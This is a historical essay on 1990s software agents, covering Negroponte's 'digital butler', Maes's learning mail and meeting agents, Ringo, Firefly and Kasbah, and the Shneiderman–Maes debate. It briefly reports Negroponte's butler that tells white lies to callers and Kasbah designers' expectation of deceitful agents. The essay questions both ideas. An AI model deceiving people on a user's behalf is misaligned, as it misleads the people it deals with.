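# Nicholas Negroponte's Media Lab and the Software Agents Dispute of the 1990s

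## Negroponte's digital butler and the MIT Media Lab

A software agent is a program that uses information about a user to act on their behalf while they do other things. In the late 1980s and the 1990s Nicholas Negroponte, director of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that such programs would replace the mouse and the menu as the usual way of using a computer. People would tell the computer what they wanted and leave the individual steps to it, as an employer does with good staff.

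Pattie Maes's group at the Lab built working agents. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who studied interfaces, objected to them out of concern for control and responsibility. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought that believing in agents diminishes people. The dispute was about interface design and, more fundamentally, about how much a program should know about a person and how much it should do without asking.

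### From the Architecture Machine to the Media Lab

Negroponte studied architecture at MIT and came to computers through computer-aided design. In 1967 he and Leon Groisser founded the Architecture Machine Group, a laboratory that mixed architecture, engineering and computing, according to Molly Wright Steenson's history in LittleSis' *MIT Architecture and Machine Group (MAMG) and MIT Media Lab*. His first book, *The Architecture Machine*, described a computer that would watch how an architect worked and talked, build a predictive model of that one person, and get better at the job over time. Stewart Brand, a writer and editor who had spent three months working at the Media Lab, traced most of the Lab's later work to this idea in *The Media Lab* (1987).

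In the late 1960s Negroponte described the partnership between person and computer as one between two associates, and he expressly rejected the model of master and slave. In 1977 he distinguished the personal computer from the personalized one, which knows its user well enough to cope with vague and inconsistent requests. He illustrated this with a five-line exchange about a hidden object that neither party names, because neither needs to. The user model, an agent's record of a person's habits, preferences and interests, therefore appeared in his work long before the butler did.

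Negroponte conceived the Media Lab in 1980 with Jerome Wiesner, a former president of MIT and science adviser to President Kennedy, and it opened in 1985, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Mission and History*. The two men had spent years travelling to raise the money. MIT barred them from approaching companies that already gave to the university, so they went to publishers, film studios and Japanese electronics firms. The restriction ended once the lab opened, and IBM and Digital Equipment Corporation became sponsors.

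Negroponte told Brand that he gave companies that asked for secrecy two choices. They could spend $300,000 on a private project and see nothing else in the building, or spend the same amount, let others see their project, and have access to $6 million worth of research. He said every company so far had chosen the second. In *Being Nicholas*, Bass's 1995 interview with him for *Wired*, Negroponte put a medium-sized sponsorship at $250,000 a year, less than the cost of two corporate scientists, and said it bought access to $25 million of work. A company that had paid for speech research and then needed holograms could use the Lab's work on them. The Lab had 105 sponsors at the time.

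Sponsors had access to all of the Lab's research but could examine very little of it closely, so much depended on what they saw during a visit. The Lab's motto was "Demo or Die". Researchers had to show an idea working, without fakery, at least once, but they did not have to turn it into a product. As Brand put it, "It sells not what works, but what might work." Negroponte usually declined money to develop an idea into a product because he thought that was the sponsor's business.

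Agents suited this arrangement because they made demonstrations that visiting executives were likely to remember. Brand watched two computers telephone each other to schedule an appointment between their absent owners. The speech group that worked on such telephones had about $500,000, mostly from the Pentagon's research agency and Japan's telephone company. The group making personalized electronic newspapers had $1 million, mostly from IBM. In 1986 Negroponte told a roomful of possible funders that personalization was the Lab's binding principle. He insisted that nobody told the faculty what to study, but Brand noted that some work languished because no sponsor wanted it.

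A demonstration is especially weak evidence for an agent, because it shows the program succeeding once, for a user who knows what it can do. Someone who lets an agent handle their mail needs it to succeed in everyday use, and needs to find out when it fails. Negroponte admitted to Bass that people probably still saw "too much show and tell and gloss" in the Lab.

### What it means to delegate

Most people in the 1990s used computers by direct manipulation, an interface style in which the user acts on visible objects by pointing and the results are immediate and reversible. To file a document, the user drags its icon into a folder, sees it land there, and can drag it out again. The computer does nothing until the user acts. The panel text in *CHI 97 Electronic Publications* (1997) describes such a computer as a passive entity, of little help with complex tasks or with searches that may take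 an indefinite time.

Delegation means handing a task to an agent and leaving it to decide the details. Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, described an agent of their own that makes the difference easy to see. A user of their Internet Softbot, built at the University of Washington, could ask for all of a certain researcher's technical reports that were not already on the user's machine. The program located the researcher's computer, connected to it to find out which reports existed, checked which of them the user already had, and only then planned the file transfers. The user stated the goal and never saw the steps. (The Softbot rarely ran for more than a few days before it needed restarting, which no household would tolerate in a butler.)

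Alan Kay, a designer of early personal computers, credited the idea of the agent to John McCarthy in the 1950s and the name to Oliver Selfridge. Kay expected people to move from manipulating objects to managing agents. Negroponte usually used the term "interface agent" for software that helps a person use a computer application or find information. He wanted agents to have knowledge of the individual user, which the Softbot largely lacked. New Scientist's *Software's special agents* (1994) opened its account of his ideas with such an agent, which searches travel agencies' computers for a holiday and already has information about its owner's liking for walking and preferred seats on different types of aircraft.

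### The argument for a butler

Negroponte used bed-making to argue for delegation in his essay "Hospital Corners", which Etzioni and Weld quote. He wrote that he knew how to make a bed properly but was glad to let somebody else do it, because he had "little interest in the direct manipulation of my bedsheets". He felt the same about managing files, routing calls and sorting large amounts of mail and news, and was ready to leave all of it to agents he trusted. Etzioni and Weld drew a sensible limit from both Negroponte's and Kay's writing, which was that direct manipulation suits tasks people enjoy. But the bed example assumes that the owner can judge the result, and an owner who never sees a wrongly discarded message can't tell that the agent made a mistake.

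Negroponte made the fuller argument in *Wired*, a magazine he had helped to finance, and then in his best-selling book *Being Digital* (1995). "Less Is More", which his *WIRED Columns* list dates to June 1994, attacked the assumption that people want as much information as a cable can carry. Optical fibre might bring 100 billion bits a second into the home, he argued, but nobody could use that many, so something had to filter them. "In truth, we want fewer bits, not more," he wrote, in a passage preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, an archive of early forecasts about the Internet.

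His example was the newspaper. At seven on a Monday morning a reader has no time to browse, and Negroponte thought that such a reader would rather pay $10 for ten pages than $1 for a hundred. An interface agent could read every newspaper, catch every broadcast, and write a personal summary. In *Being Digital* he described a summary that mixed headlines with small items about acquaintances, people the reader would meet the next day, and places the reader was about to go. He acknowledged that on Sunday afternoons people like to come across things they were not looking for. A summary built on known interests is poorly suited to providing them.

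A filter like this needs a model of its reader, which a questionnaire will not produce. Negroponte compared the software agent to an estate agent, who learns a client's taste by showing them houses and noting how well each one suits them. He wrote in *Being Digital* that interface agents "must learn and develop over time, like human friends and assistants". They need two kinds of knowledge, one about a field and one about the person in relation to that field. However well an agent understands the news, it can't produce a useful Monday summary without knowing whom the reader is meeting on Tuesday.

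The best metaphor Negroponte could find for an interface was a well-trained English butler who answers the telephone, recognizes the callers, picks the right moment to interrupt, and "may even tell a white lie on your behalf", according to the excerpt in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. The butler treats callers he knows better than strangers, and Negroponte thought that was fine.

This last step is larger than it seems. Information overload is a reason for a filter, and a good filter needs a model of the person, but neither justifies a program that speaks to other people in its owner's name, ranks them and deceives them. The butler metaphor adds those powers because human butlers have them. The image of a single, all-seeing butler is also misleading, as Negroponte knew. *Nicholas Negroponte on the computer as a theatrical experience* (Tebbutt, 1989) reports a lecture in which he was already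 talking about a "society" of agents inside the computer. In *Being Digital* he expected many small programs, each pretty good at one thing and very good at communicating with the others.

Bass objected that the talk of butlers and chauffeurs was "classist", and asked Negroponte what would happen if the computers became the masters. He replied that people constantly delegate to those who know more than they do, such as airline pilots. This is a good defence of delegating to experts, but it doesn't justify letting a digital butler know about its user's friends, habits and mail. The butler's whole value depends on that knowledge, while a pilot can fly passengers safely without it.

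### The dangers he named himself

Negroponte raised this problem in his June 1994 column, writing that people were comfortable with an all-knowing agent in their television set, pocket or car, but were rightly less comfortable with one in the network. He noted that plenty of butlers and maids had testified against their former employers. The Elon/Pew Predictions Database quotes him as writing that "our most trusted agents, by definition, know the most about us." A better agent can therefore reveal more about its user.

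Negroponte returned to the subject in March 1995, in a column called "Double Agents". One kind of agent would stay with its owner, on the wrist or in the radio, and pick out what mattered from broadcasts. Since it only listened, its owner could more or less seal it off. Another kind would travel the Net, carrying messages and looking for things and people. Negroponte worried about this second kind, which designers would have to make tamper-proof and protect from what he called "agent-napping". In answer to anyone who found that silly, he predicted that courts would agonize over whether an agent could testify against its owner.

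His remaining worry in the "Double Agents" column was that companies could pool their records about people, whether or not those people owned an agent. Every card payment, supermarket checkout and postal delivery leaves a record. These records were still held separately, but the video-rental chain Blockbuster, American Express and the telephone company could combine theirs in a few keystrokes. If this continued, he wrote, "you are but an approximation of your own computer model". He also noted that electronic servants would pass on gossip much faster than cooks and maids do. This is in tension with *Being Digital*, where he counts easy communication between agents among their merits.

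Negroponte thought that agents could also help protect privacy. Marketers at the time guessed at customers' reasons from their purchases. A person could instead tell an agent what they wanted, and the agent could pass this on to the market anonymously. Sellers would then have no model of the customer, but the agent would contain a much more complete one, so privacy would again depend on making the agent tamper-proof. In his interview with Bass, Negroponte called the loss of privacy "the dark side of the Net". He also conceded that the dangers described in the epilogue of *Being Digital* had not been his main concern when he wrote the book.

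### Weiser's invisible computer

Mark Weiser, who ran the computer science laboratory at Xerox PARC in California, objected to the butler on other grounds. He was developing ubiquitous computing, in which hundreds of small, connected devices are spread through a room and nobody thinks of them as computers. In his October 1992 talk *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?*, Weiser (1992) quoted Negroponte on the butler and criticized the idea. He followed the talk with an essay, which OSnews' *Computers should not act like human beings* dates to January 1994.

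Weiser (1993), in *The World is not a Desktop*, the draft of that essay, starts from the claim that a good tool is invisible. Someone wearing eyeglasses looks at the world, and a blind man using a cane feels the street. As Weiser understood it, the agent was meant to be like a human being, "only more obedient", and he distrusted the appeal of that idea. People often misunderstand each other, and even two people need time and attention to keep working well together. In his view, a computer that someone must talk to, command or have a relationship with takes up too much of their attention.

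In the 1992 talk, Weiser gave the example of a cockpit in which an agent acts as a co-pilot and calls out "collision, collision, go right and down". He preferred to show the surrounding airspace in the background all the time, so that the pilot would no more fly into another aircraft than walk into a wall. He also doubted that people know what they want well enough for an assistant to fetch it. He thought they muddle through and never do exactly the same thing twice. This challenges the central part of Negroponte's case, because a model drawn from past behaviour is only as reliable as that behaviour is regular. By November 1994, Weiser also argued that the ideal of the computer as assistant insults human assistants and misplaces trust (Weiser 1994).

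Yet in the same talk, Weiser listed the weak points of his own position, and two of them help Negroponte considerably. He conceded that a good butler is also invisible, and that an agent is the better model for some jobs, such as filtering information and controlling who can reach a person. Negroponte's argument began with those two jobs, in his examples of the Monday newspaper and the telephone.

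Negroponte answered in *Being Digital*, without naming anyone, in the chapter that appears online as Negroponte (1995), *Digital Fables and Foibles*. He wrote that some people present ubiquitous computing as the opposite of interface agents, when the two are "one and the same". In his example, an early flight to Dallas is delayed, so the alarm clock rings later and the car service gets word of the change. The user gives no commands, and Weiser could hardly have objected. But in the same passage, a digital butler decides to put a call through and the nearest doorknob says "Excuse me, madam", so a computer is still asking for the user's attention.

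The reply answers the question of where computers should be, but it does not settle where knowledge about a person should be kept. Weiser's slides contrasted a "single locus of information about me", which he attributed to the agent approach, with partial information scattered by place, time and situation. Negroponte's many small programs resemble the scattered arrangement only if they do not share information, and the example of the late flight to Dallas requires them to share it.

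### Who would browse the Net?

In "Double Agents" Negroponte argued that browsers such as Mosaic, the program that had made the World Wide Web popular, were not the only future. He predicted that in time almost as few humans would browse the Net as then used libraries, because "[a]gents will be doing that for most of us", as quoted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. He set no date, and he was less sure than this sounds. In *Being Digital*, published weeks earlier, he had written that surfing the Internet would not abate and was one kind of behaviour among others, closer to direct manipulation than to delegation.

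In *On AI agents*, Karpf recalls that Negroponte and his colleagues insisted in the early 1990s that the age of software agents was imminent, and observes that people got algorithmic feeds and the infinite scroll instead of digital butlers. Karpf does not think agents are impossible. He grants that the companies now promising them have the money, much of the technology and probably some of the demand. His doubt comes from the feeds. Facebook's feed is personalized, and it chooses for each reader from far more than anyone could read, which is much of what Negroponte asked for in 1994. But Facebook designed it to keep people on Facebook, while a butler is supposed to work for its user.

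## The agents built by Pattie Maes's group

Pattie Maes came to software agents from robotics. After earning a doctorate in computer science in Brussels, she wrote to the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks in 1989 to say that she had money and was coming for two months, according to strategy+business' *Pattie Maes and Her Agents Provocateurs*. Brooks built small, insect-like robots that adapted after making mistakes, while most of his colleagues were trying to write knowledge into programs by hand. One of the robots he and Maes worked on stumbled at first and gradually learned to walk. In 1991 Maes founded the Software Agents Group at the Media Lab, where she applied the same approach to software. An agent would start with very little knowledge and learn the rest from its user.

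Maes set out the programme in a 1994 paper, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, which deals with two problems. The first, competence, is how an agent acquires the knowledge to decide when and how to help. The second, trust, is how to guarantee that "the user feels comfortable delegating tasks to an agent", in the wording of lecture notes from Brandeis University.

In her view, existing agents did badly on both counts. Some mail programs let people write their own sorting rules, but the user had to notice that a rule would help, express it in an abstract language and keep it up to date. Other agents relied on specialists to enter knowledge about the task and the user in advance. That took an enormous amount of work, and the knowledge stayed fixed when the user's habits changed. Users also had to depend on a program whose limits they didn't know.

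*Learning Interface Agents* (1993), by Maes and Kozierok, gives two preconditions for Maes's alternative. The user's work must contain a lot of repetition, or there is nothing to learn, and the repetition must differ between users, or a program with built-in knowledge would probably do better. Mail and meetings met both conditions.

### How the mail and meeting agents learned

Maes and her student Robyn Kozierok used memory-based learning, in which an agent predicts what a user will do in a new situation from the most similar situations it has stored. The mail agent recorded what the user did with each message, along with features such as the sender, the other recipients, the keywords in the subject line and whether the user had replied. The meeting agent used 32 features, covering the invitation, any conflicting meetings and the state of the user's calendar that day and week. The programmers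 chose these features, so an agent could not learn from anything they had left out.

When a new message arrived, the agent measured its distance from every stored message as a weighted sum of the differences between their features. A feature got more weight if it had predicted the user's past actions well. For example, if someone always filed mail from a certain sender in the same folder, the sender's name got a large weight. Recalculating all the weights was slow, so the designers proposed doing it overnight or during lunch.

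The agent then took the closest few cases, five in the meeting experiment, and gave each possible action a score by adding up 1/distance for the cases in which the user had taken it. The action with the highest score became the prediction. To decide whether to do anything about it, the agent also calculated a confidence:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂)/5

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest case that supports the prediction and n₁ is the number of supporting cases within a set maximum distance. The terms d₂ and n₂ are the same quantities for cases in which the user did something else. The agent treated a negative result as zero.

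In an example with invented numbers, a message arrives from a mailing list, and all five of the nearest stored messages are within the maximum distance. The user filed four of them, at distances 2, 4, 4 and 5, and deleted one, at distance 4. Filing scores 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 1.2 and deleting scores 0.25, so the agent predicts filing. Its confidence is (1 − (2/4) ÷ (4/1)) × 5/5, or 0.875.

The user sets two confidence thresholds. The agent may suggest an action when its confidence is above the tell-me threshold, and may carry the action out without asking when its confidence is above the higher do-it threshold. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9, the agent in the example would offer to file the message and wait. Suppose it had little experience, and only two stored messages were close enough to count, one filed at distance 2 and one deleted at distance 4. Its confidence would be (1 − 2/4)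 × 2/5, or 0.2, and it would make no suggestion.

Users could set a separate threshold for each kind of action, and so require more confidence before the agent did something hard to reverse, such as deleting a message. They could also ask for a report of everything it had done on its own. The agent explained each suggestion by showing earlier cases in which the user had done the same thing. These features address the problem of trust by letting a person hand over work gradually and check the results. But a confidence score of 0.875 measures how close and how consistent the stored cases are, not the probability that the prediction is right. A user can choose a sensible threshold only after seeing how often predictions at that level are correct. Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, planned to show users graphs of this relationship.

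The agents also learned from corrections. If the user ignored a suggestion and did something else, the agent stored the user's action as a new case. The meeting agent also asked whether it had misjudged the importance of a person or topic, and adjusted its ratings accordingly. If the user accepted an invitation that the agent had expected them to decline, the sender's rating could rise. Users could train the mail agent directly by making up a message with only the sender filled in and dragging it into a folder. When the memory was full, the agent deleted the oldest cases, which also helped it keep up with changing habits.

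### What the tests found

Kozierok and Maes tested the meeting agents on simulated data to run several months of scheduling quickly. They invented a research group of a professor, her director and six students, mostly based on real people. They gave each member a timetable and preferences, wrote a series of invitations, and decided from those characteristics how everyone would respond. Seven agents then tried to predict the responses.

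Kozierok and Maes discarded each agent's first five predictions as essentially random. After that, errors became much rarer and confidence in correct predictions began to rise, while confidence in wrong ones stayed low. One user had complicated preferences but disliked regular weekly meetings, and so generated many similar one-off requests. These were easier to predict than the user's complicated preferences would suggest, which fits the condition about repetition.

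The test shows that the method can recover a pattern when one exists. It is much weaker evidence about real offices, because the researchers had derived the responses from tidy descriptions of each person. Maes and Kozierok expected the inconsistencies of real users to slow the agents down, and they had only just begun testing the calendar on colleagues. Weiser's doubt about whether people do the same thing twice was therefore still unresolved.

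The agents also twice found a time for a meeting of the whole group. Each agent rated the available times for its user and rated the importance of the other participants on a scale from −100 to +100. The agent arranging the meeting multiplied each person's preference for a time by the total importance the others had assigned to that person, and added the results. Everyone could accept both times it found. The second was less convenient for two people, but a check by hand found nothing better.

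This formula expresses in arithmetic the ranking of callers that Negroponte gave his butler. Oddly, if someone's total importance were negative, their preference for a time would make that time less likely to be chosen. Even without negative totals, the formula gives more weight to the preferences of important people, and a student who lost an afternoon to a meeting would have trouble finding out why.

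A new agent was of little use until it had collected enough cases. In *Collaborative Interface Agents*, Lashkari, Metral and Maes (1994) let it consult the agents of other users. An inexperienced agent sent out a description of the situation and asked what their users would do. It then weighted each answer by the other agent's confidence and by how well that agent had predicted its own user's behaviour before. An agent lost more trust for a wrong answer given with high confidence than for one given with low confidence.

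They tested this on the real mail of two graduate students in their group, about 100 messages each over three days. Even with a tell-me threshold of only 0.1, the newcomer's agent, working alone, needed about 40 examples before it could make suggestions consistently. When it consulted the other student's experienced agent, it made accurate predictions with high confidence from the start.

The two students belonged to the same research group and both filed messages from the same music mailing list, so the experienced agent was unusually well suited to help. Sharing help also reduces privacy, because an agent has to describe some of the message to another person's agent, and the answer reveals something about how that person handles their mail.

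### Ringo and the move to Firefly

The mail agent could compare messages by their senders and subject lines. Music was harder because computers of the time could extract little from a recording that would predict whether someone would like it. Filters based on content also tended to recommend more of what a person already knew. To address these problems, the group built Ringo, a music service that used collaborative filtering, which recommends items to a person based on the ratings of people with similar tastes.

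Ringo opened on 1 July 1994. New users received a list of 125 artists by email and rated those they knew from 1 ("Pass the earplugs") to 7, for a favourite they couldn't live without, with 4 as the neutral point. Part of the list consisted of artists whom many people had already rated, so that users would have something in common, and the rest was random. Shardanand and Maes (1995), in *Social Information Filtering*, compared several ways of turning the ratings into predictions. The one they preferred measured the similarity of two users by this formula:

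similarity = Σ(x − 4)(y − 4) ÷ √(Σ(x − 4)² × Σ(y − 4)²)

For each artist both people have rated, x is one person's rating and y is the other's. Two ratings on the same side of 4 raise the similarity, and ratings on opposite sides lower it. The standard correlation coefficient uses each person's average in place of 4. This is a problem for people who rate only music they like, because a 6 from someone who otherwise gives 7s counts as a dislike.

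Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one user rates three artists 7, 6 and 2 and another rates them 6, 5 and 1. The differences from 4 are 3, 2 and −2 for the first user and 2, 1 and −3 for the second. The top of the formula is 6 + 2 + 6 = 14, the bottom is √(17 × 14), or about 15.4, and the similarity is about 0.91. Ringo ignored users below a chosen similarity and averaged the remaining users' ratings, weighted by similarity. If two users with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 rated a new artist 7 and 4, the prediction would be (0.9 × 7 + 0.7 × 4) ÷ 1.6, or about 5.7.

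To test the methods, Shardanand and Maes randomly removed 20% of the ratings from each of 1,000 users' profiles and predicted them from the rest. For comparison, they predicted every missing rating from the artist's average score, which is not personalized. Another method compared artists instead of people, and predicted a rating from the user's own ratings of similar artists. The table gives the average size of the error in points on the seven-point scale, with any minimum similarity in brackets.

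| Method | Error, all ratings | Error, ratings of 1–2 and 6–7 | Share of ratings it could predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artist's average score | 1.3 | 1.8 | 90% |
| Standard correlation (0.35) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 99% |
| Correlation around 4 (0.6) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 91% |
| Similar artists (0.7) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 65% |

Across all ratings, personalization improved predictions very little. It helped mainly with strong likes and dislikes, where the preferred method cut the average error from 1.8 points to 1.2. These cases matter most because people don't want recommendations of music they are indifferent to. The method that compared artists was slightly more accurate still, but it could not predict about a third of the ratings. All the hidden ratings were for artists the user had already chosen to rate, so the test did not measure how people liked music that was new to them.

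Ringo had 2,100 users by September 1994. Users complained about its recommendations in early messages but later called it "unnervingly accurate". Shardanand and Maes attributed the change to the growing number of people whose tastes Ringo could compare. Many users still had to rate one or two more rounds of artists before they got good recommendations. Ringo could recommend music quite unlike anything a user had rated before, so it offered some of the chance discoveries that Negroponte's personal newspaper would have lacked. But the user model moved to a central server, where it was useful only in combination with other users' models.

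A Web version called HOMR (Helpful Online Music Recommendation service) followed in late 1994. MIT Media Lab's *Intelligent Agent* traces the company Firefly to HOMR and related projects. According to *Firefly Network*, a Stanford business school case by Brynjolfsson and Charlet (1998), researchers from the Lab founded the company in March 1995. It was first called Agents, Inc., although people later disputed whether its website contained anything a user would recognize as an agent. Firefly licensed its recommendation software to the bookseller Barnes & Noble. Amazon then bought similar technology from Net Perceptions, a competitor of Firefly.

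Microsoft (1998) announced on 9 April 1998 that it would buy Firefly, which it described as a leader in privacy technology, and did not mention music. Firefly's Passport let people control their personal data and decide which sites could use it. strategy+business put the price at $40 million in stock and reported that Microsoft later used Passport much more than the recommendation software, because users were concerned about privacy. Internet News' *Microsoft to Acquire Firefly* (1998) noted that the terms were undisclosed, that reports put the price below $40 million, and that Firefly had not always met expectations. The sale suggests that control over user models had a market value of its own, but it is poor evidence that people wanted agents.

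Other agents from the Lab gave advice while their users worked. Henry Lieberman's Letizia, which UMBC AgentWeb's *Interface Agents* (2005) lists among its examples, suggested web pages as its user browsed. Bradley Rhodes's Remembrance Agent displayed old notes and messages related to what a person was typing. Leonard Foner's Yenta compared its user's interests with those recorded by other people's agents to introduce people with shared interests.

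### Kasbah

An agent that recommends the wrong album wastes a few minutes of the listener's time, but the agents in Maes's 1995 *Scientific American* article, *Intelligent Software*, also make purchases and represent people in their absence. She asks whether users should be responsible for what their agents do. In 1996, Anthony Chavez and Maes built such a system, Kasbah, an online marketplace in which agents bought and sold goods for their users.

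A seller told the agent what the item was, the initial asking price, the lowest acceptable price and the deadline for the sale. A buyer gave the corresponding instructions, with a highest acceptable price instead of a lowest. The marketplace gave each agent a list of possible trading partners, and the agent chose which to approach, made offers and changed its price as the deadline approached. Users could require their approval before the agent closed a deal.

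Suppose a seller's agent starts at $12 and lowers its price by five cents a day, reaching $9 after 60 days. A buyer's agent starts on the same day at $8 and raises its offer by five cents a day, up to $11. Assume each agent accepts any offer at least as good as its current price. After t days, the seller's agent asks for 12 − 0.05t dollars and the buyer's agent offers 8 + 0.05t dollars. The two are equal when 0.1t = 4, so the agents agree on day 40 at $10.

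The agents need no user model for this beyond a few numbers that the user has typed in. This makes Kasbah easier to understand and predict than the mail agent, but the other side can predict it just as easily. A buyer who guessed how the seller's agent worked could refuse to raise the offer until day 60 and then pay $9, as long as nobody else bought the item first. Even without such a trick, a seller whose agent lowered its price slowly at first and steeply at the end would do better against the same buyer. If the reduction were proportional to the cube of the time elapsed, the agents would meet at about $10.42 around day 48.

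Chavez and Maes foresaw that some agents would be deceitful. User approval gives only limited protection against this. A user can reject a final price of $10 as too low, but cannot tell from the price alone whether another buyer would have paid $11, or whether the agent ever approached that buyer.

Language models can now bargain in ordinary sentences, but they are still weak at choosing whom to deal with. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which language-model agents acted for customers and businesses, with 100 customers and 300 businesses in the initial experiments. The customers' agents searched for businesses, discussed terms and paid. Under ideal search conditions, the best models came close to the best possible results for customers. But all the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a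 quick response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Similarly, Kasbah's agents closed with the first partner who met their current price, but their users could read this rule and change the numbers.

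## The 1997 debate between Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes

Ben Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 and headed the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland. He and Maes discussed how to unite direct manipulation with agents on a conference panel, *Dealing with complexity* (Riecken, Maes and colleagues, 1995). They debated the two approaches twice in 1997, in January at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference and in March in Atlanta at CHI 97, a large annual conference on human-computer interaction.

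The organizers of the Atlanta conference expected about 2,500 people to attend. CHI 97's *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997) named Jim Miller of Apple as the debate's referee and predicted a "huge impact" on interface design. That November, the magazine *interactions* printed excerpts from both debates as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Jim Alty, who chaired the January session, is the moderator in the printed text, so most of the exchanges probably come from that session.

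### Shneiderman's case for control

Shneiderman told the audience that responsibility would be the central issue. He wanted interfaces to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable, because people who can foresee what a system will do are willing to take responsibility for what they do with it. In his paper for the January conference, *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he argued that direct manipulation produces these qualities because users can see at once whether an action brings them closer to their goal and can change direction if it does not.

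Shneiderman's first demonstration was FilmFinder, a program for choosing a film. It showed 1,500 films as coloured dots, arranged left to right by year and bottom to top by popularity in video rentals. The user could move a slider to remove films that were too long, or press a button to keep only dramas, and the display changed within 100 milliseconds. When fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared, and clicking on one brought up a description and the cast.

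A general-purpose version of the software displayed 4,700 juvenile justice cases. It plotted each offender by age and by how many days officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and many more cases than expected were well over the limit. The display also had some yellow lines, which the researchers first took for a bug. When they clicked on the lines, they found cases from a single county, all brought in on the same day for drug possession. The police had carried out drug raids, and officials had put everyone on treatment plans at the same time. Shneiderman said it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

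This is a good example of finding something nobody was looking for. A program could easily have searched for groups of cases with the same date, charge and county, but somebody would first have had to think of searching for them. The example also depends on tidy records, with an age and a number of days for every case, and on an analyst with time to look at them. Like the Media Lab's demonstrations, it is one success that the speaker selected. Shneiderman had firmer evidence in his paper, where he reported that people found information faster with FilmFinder and a similar program for house-hunting than with queries in ordinary language.

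Shneiderman was sceptical about programs that learn by watching. Allen Cypher had built one called Eager, which looked for repetition in a person's work. When it recognized two similar sequences of actions, it displayed a small smiling cat and offered to do the rest. Cypher's test with seven people went well on two tasks, but Shneiderman noted that the approach had proved difficult to generalize. He expected users to lose trust quickly in a program that sometimes guessed wrong. He thought asking permission first would help, but the question itself could interrupt and annoy them. Such interruptions would be a problem for Maes's tell-me threshold, which avoids unwanted actions by producing more suggestions.

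Shneiderman wanted people to record repeated actions themselves as graphical macros, or set up automatic processes on control panels, much as a driver sets cruise control. This keeps the program predictable, but it also leaves users with the kind of work that Maes had complained about in mail-sorting rules.

Shneiderman's harshest criticism was of anthropomorphic interfaces, which present the computer as a person or character. He said that they mislead designers, deceive users, make users more anxious about computers and take away their sense of having done the job themselves. His evidence was a list of commercial failures, including talking bank machines, an automated postal clerk called Postal Buddy, and Microsoft Bob, a program that used cartoon characters as on-screen partners. These failures show that customers did not want the products, but not that a human-like manner was the reason,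 because none of the machines could hold much of a conversation.

### Maes's case for delegation

Maes began by stressing that an agent takes the initiative and adapts when its user's interests change. She avoided the terms "intelligent agent" and "autonomous agent" because she thought they caused even more confusion.

Maes argued that the current style of interface had been invented under conditions that no longer held. Twenty years earlier, a computer contained a limited number of files, all where the user had put them. Now the screen was becoming a window onto the Web, where other people constantly added, moved and removed things. She thought nobody could visualize the Web because it had no structure. The typical user, once a professional, would soon be a consumer who couldn't program a video recorder. People also used computers for more and more tasks, and in her view anyone with too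 much to do eventually has to delegate.

In *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), the text for the Atlanta panel, Maes added that agents would give almost anyone the kind of support staff that only a privileged few then had. This is a better answer to the complaint that digital butlers are "classist" than the one Negroponte gave Bass. But her premises support a weaker conclusion than she drew. A search engine also helps untrained people with a changing, unstructured Web, and it can do so without modeling the user or acting before someone types a query.

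Maes then corrected three misconceptions about agents. The first was that they were an alternative to direct manipulation. She explained that an agent works with an application alongside its user, who still needs a good interface. The second was that agents had to look or talk like people, which most did not. The third was that they depended on traditional artificial intelligence, in which programmers write down knowledge for the computer to reason with. Maes said that most of the commercially successful agents relied on machine learning or on instructions from their users. Agents that rely on users' instructions are close to Shneiderman's macros. Maes's first correction is hard to reconcile with her own Atlanta text, in which she wrote that for untrained consumers direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation".

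Maes set two conditions for a successful agent. Users must understand what the agent does and what its limits are, and they must never feel out of control, even though they can hand tasks over to it. She compared delegating to an agent with taking her car to a mechanic. She didn't know exactly how the mechanic would fix it, and didn't mind, as long as the job was done reasonably well and saved her time.

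Maes tried to meet these conditions with the thresholds and activity reports in her mail agent. However, she referred sometimes to having control and sometimes to feeling in control. Users can feel in control when they are not if an agent makes a mistake they never see. Shneiderman also often spoke of the "feeling" or "sense" of control, but his displays at least let users check at every step whether they had it.

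### How far they agreed

Shneiderman replied that there were two Pattie Maeses and that he preferred the new one. The old one, he said, had written that agents would appear on the screen as living entities with animated faces. Maes answered that Shneiderman was quoting her group's separate work on synthetic characters, and she agreed that the most successful agents so far were "pretty much invisible".

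Shneiderman praised Firefly, the recommendation service from Maes's company, but said he could not find any agents on its website. He said the only trace of them was in the company's former name, and that what he saw was a lovely direct manipulation interface. Maes said the site did have an agent, which kept track of users' preferences and told them about people they might want to talk to.

Shneiderman then conceded "half a point". He distinguished the interface, which should be predictable, from the processes underneath it, which could adapt freely as long as the user could still predict the result. When someone saves a file, the computer uses a complicated process to choose its location on the disk, but the user just gets the file back. A car engine adjusts to the temperature while the accelerator works as usual.

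The comparison with storing a file does not quite fit Firefly. A file comes back unchanged wherever the computer stored it, whereas collaborative filtering determines which albums a person sees. Two people who press the same button get different lists, and neither can work out why without knowing other people's ratings. Shneiderman's condition, if taken strictly, rules out much of what he praised, but if it only requires the buttons to behave consistently, Maes could accept it without changing anything.

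Maes proposed adding an agent to FilmFinder that would learn which films a person liked and highlight parts of the display. The person could still move the sliders. She thought that people sometimes wanted to be couch potatoes and have a film suggested to them. Someone in the audience asked whether the field would end up with a "Shneider-Maes". When Maes suggested that she and Shneiderman had both changed, Alty called for the last question "before they start kissing".

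### Costly errors and responsibility

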